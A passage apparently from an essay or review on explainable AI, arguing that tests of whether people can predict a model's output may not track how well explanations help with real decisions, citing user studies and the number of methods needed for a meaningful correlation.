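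It is harder to defend the claim that understanding a model leads to better decisions. In the apartment experiments, people who couldn't see the two-feature model's weights were worse at predicting the model but better at correcting its price for an apartment it had overpriced. This shouldn't have happened if people had to be able to predict the model to catch its mistakes.

How much it matters that an explanation fails a prediction test depends on the end task. A doctor who decides in advance which scans to leave to an AI has to anticipate its output, so an explanation that doesn't improve prediction is of little use. But a doctor checking a finished output may need to spot only one visible mistake, which doesn't require being able to predict the AI's next answer.

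A simulation test is more likely to predict success on an end task if both require the same kind of inference, because an explanation can help people answer one question but not another. This happened when crowd workers used LIME and SHAP.

The experiments that included real decisions compared too few explanations to measure how closely simulatability correlates with success on an end task. Buçinca and colleagues compared two kinds of explanation, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues compared four presentations of a model. With five explanation methods, the correlation between simulatability gain and improvement on the end task would have to reach 0.88 to be statistically significant at the usual threshold, compared with 0.45 for 20 methods.

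An experiment on that scale would need separate groups for the two measurements, since guessing the model's output may influence the decision that follows. It would also need to run the end task for all 20 methods, which is what researchers use the simpler tests to avoid.
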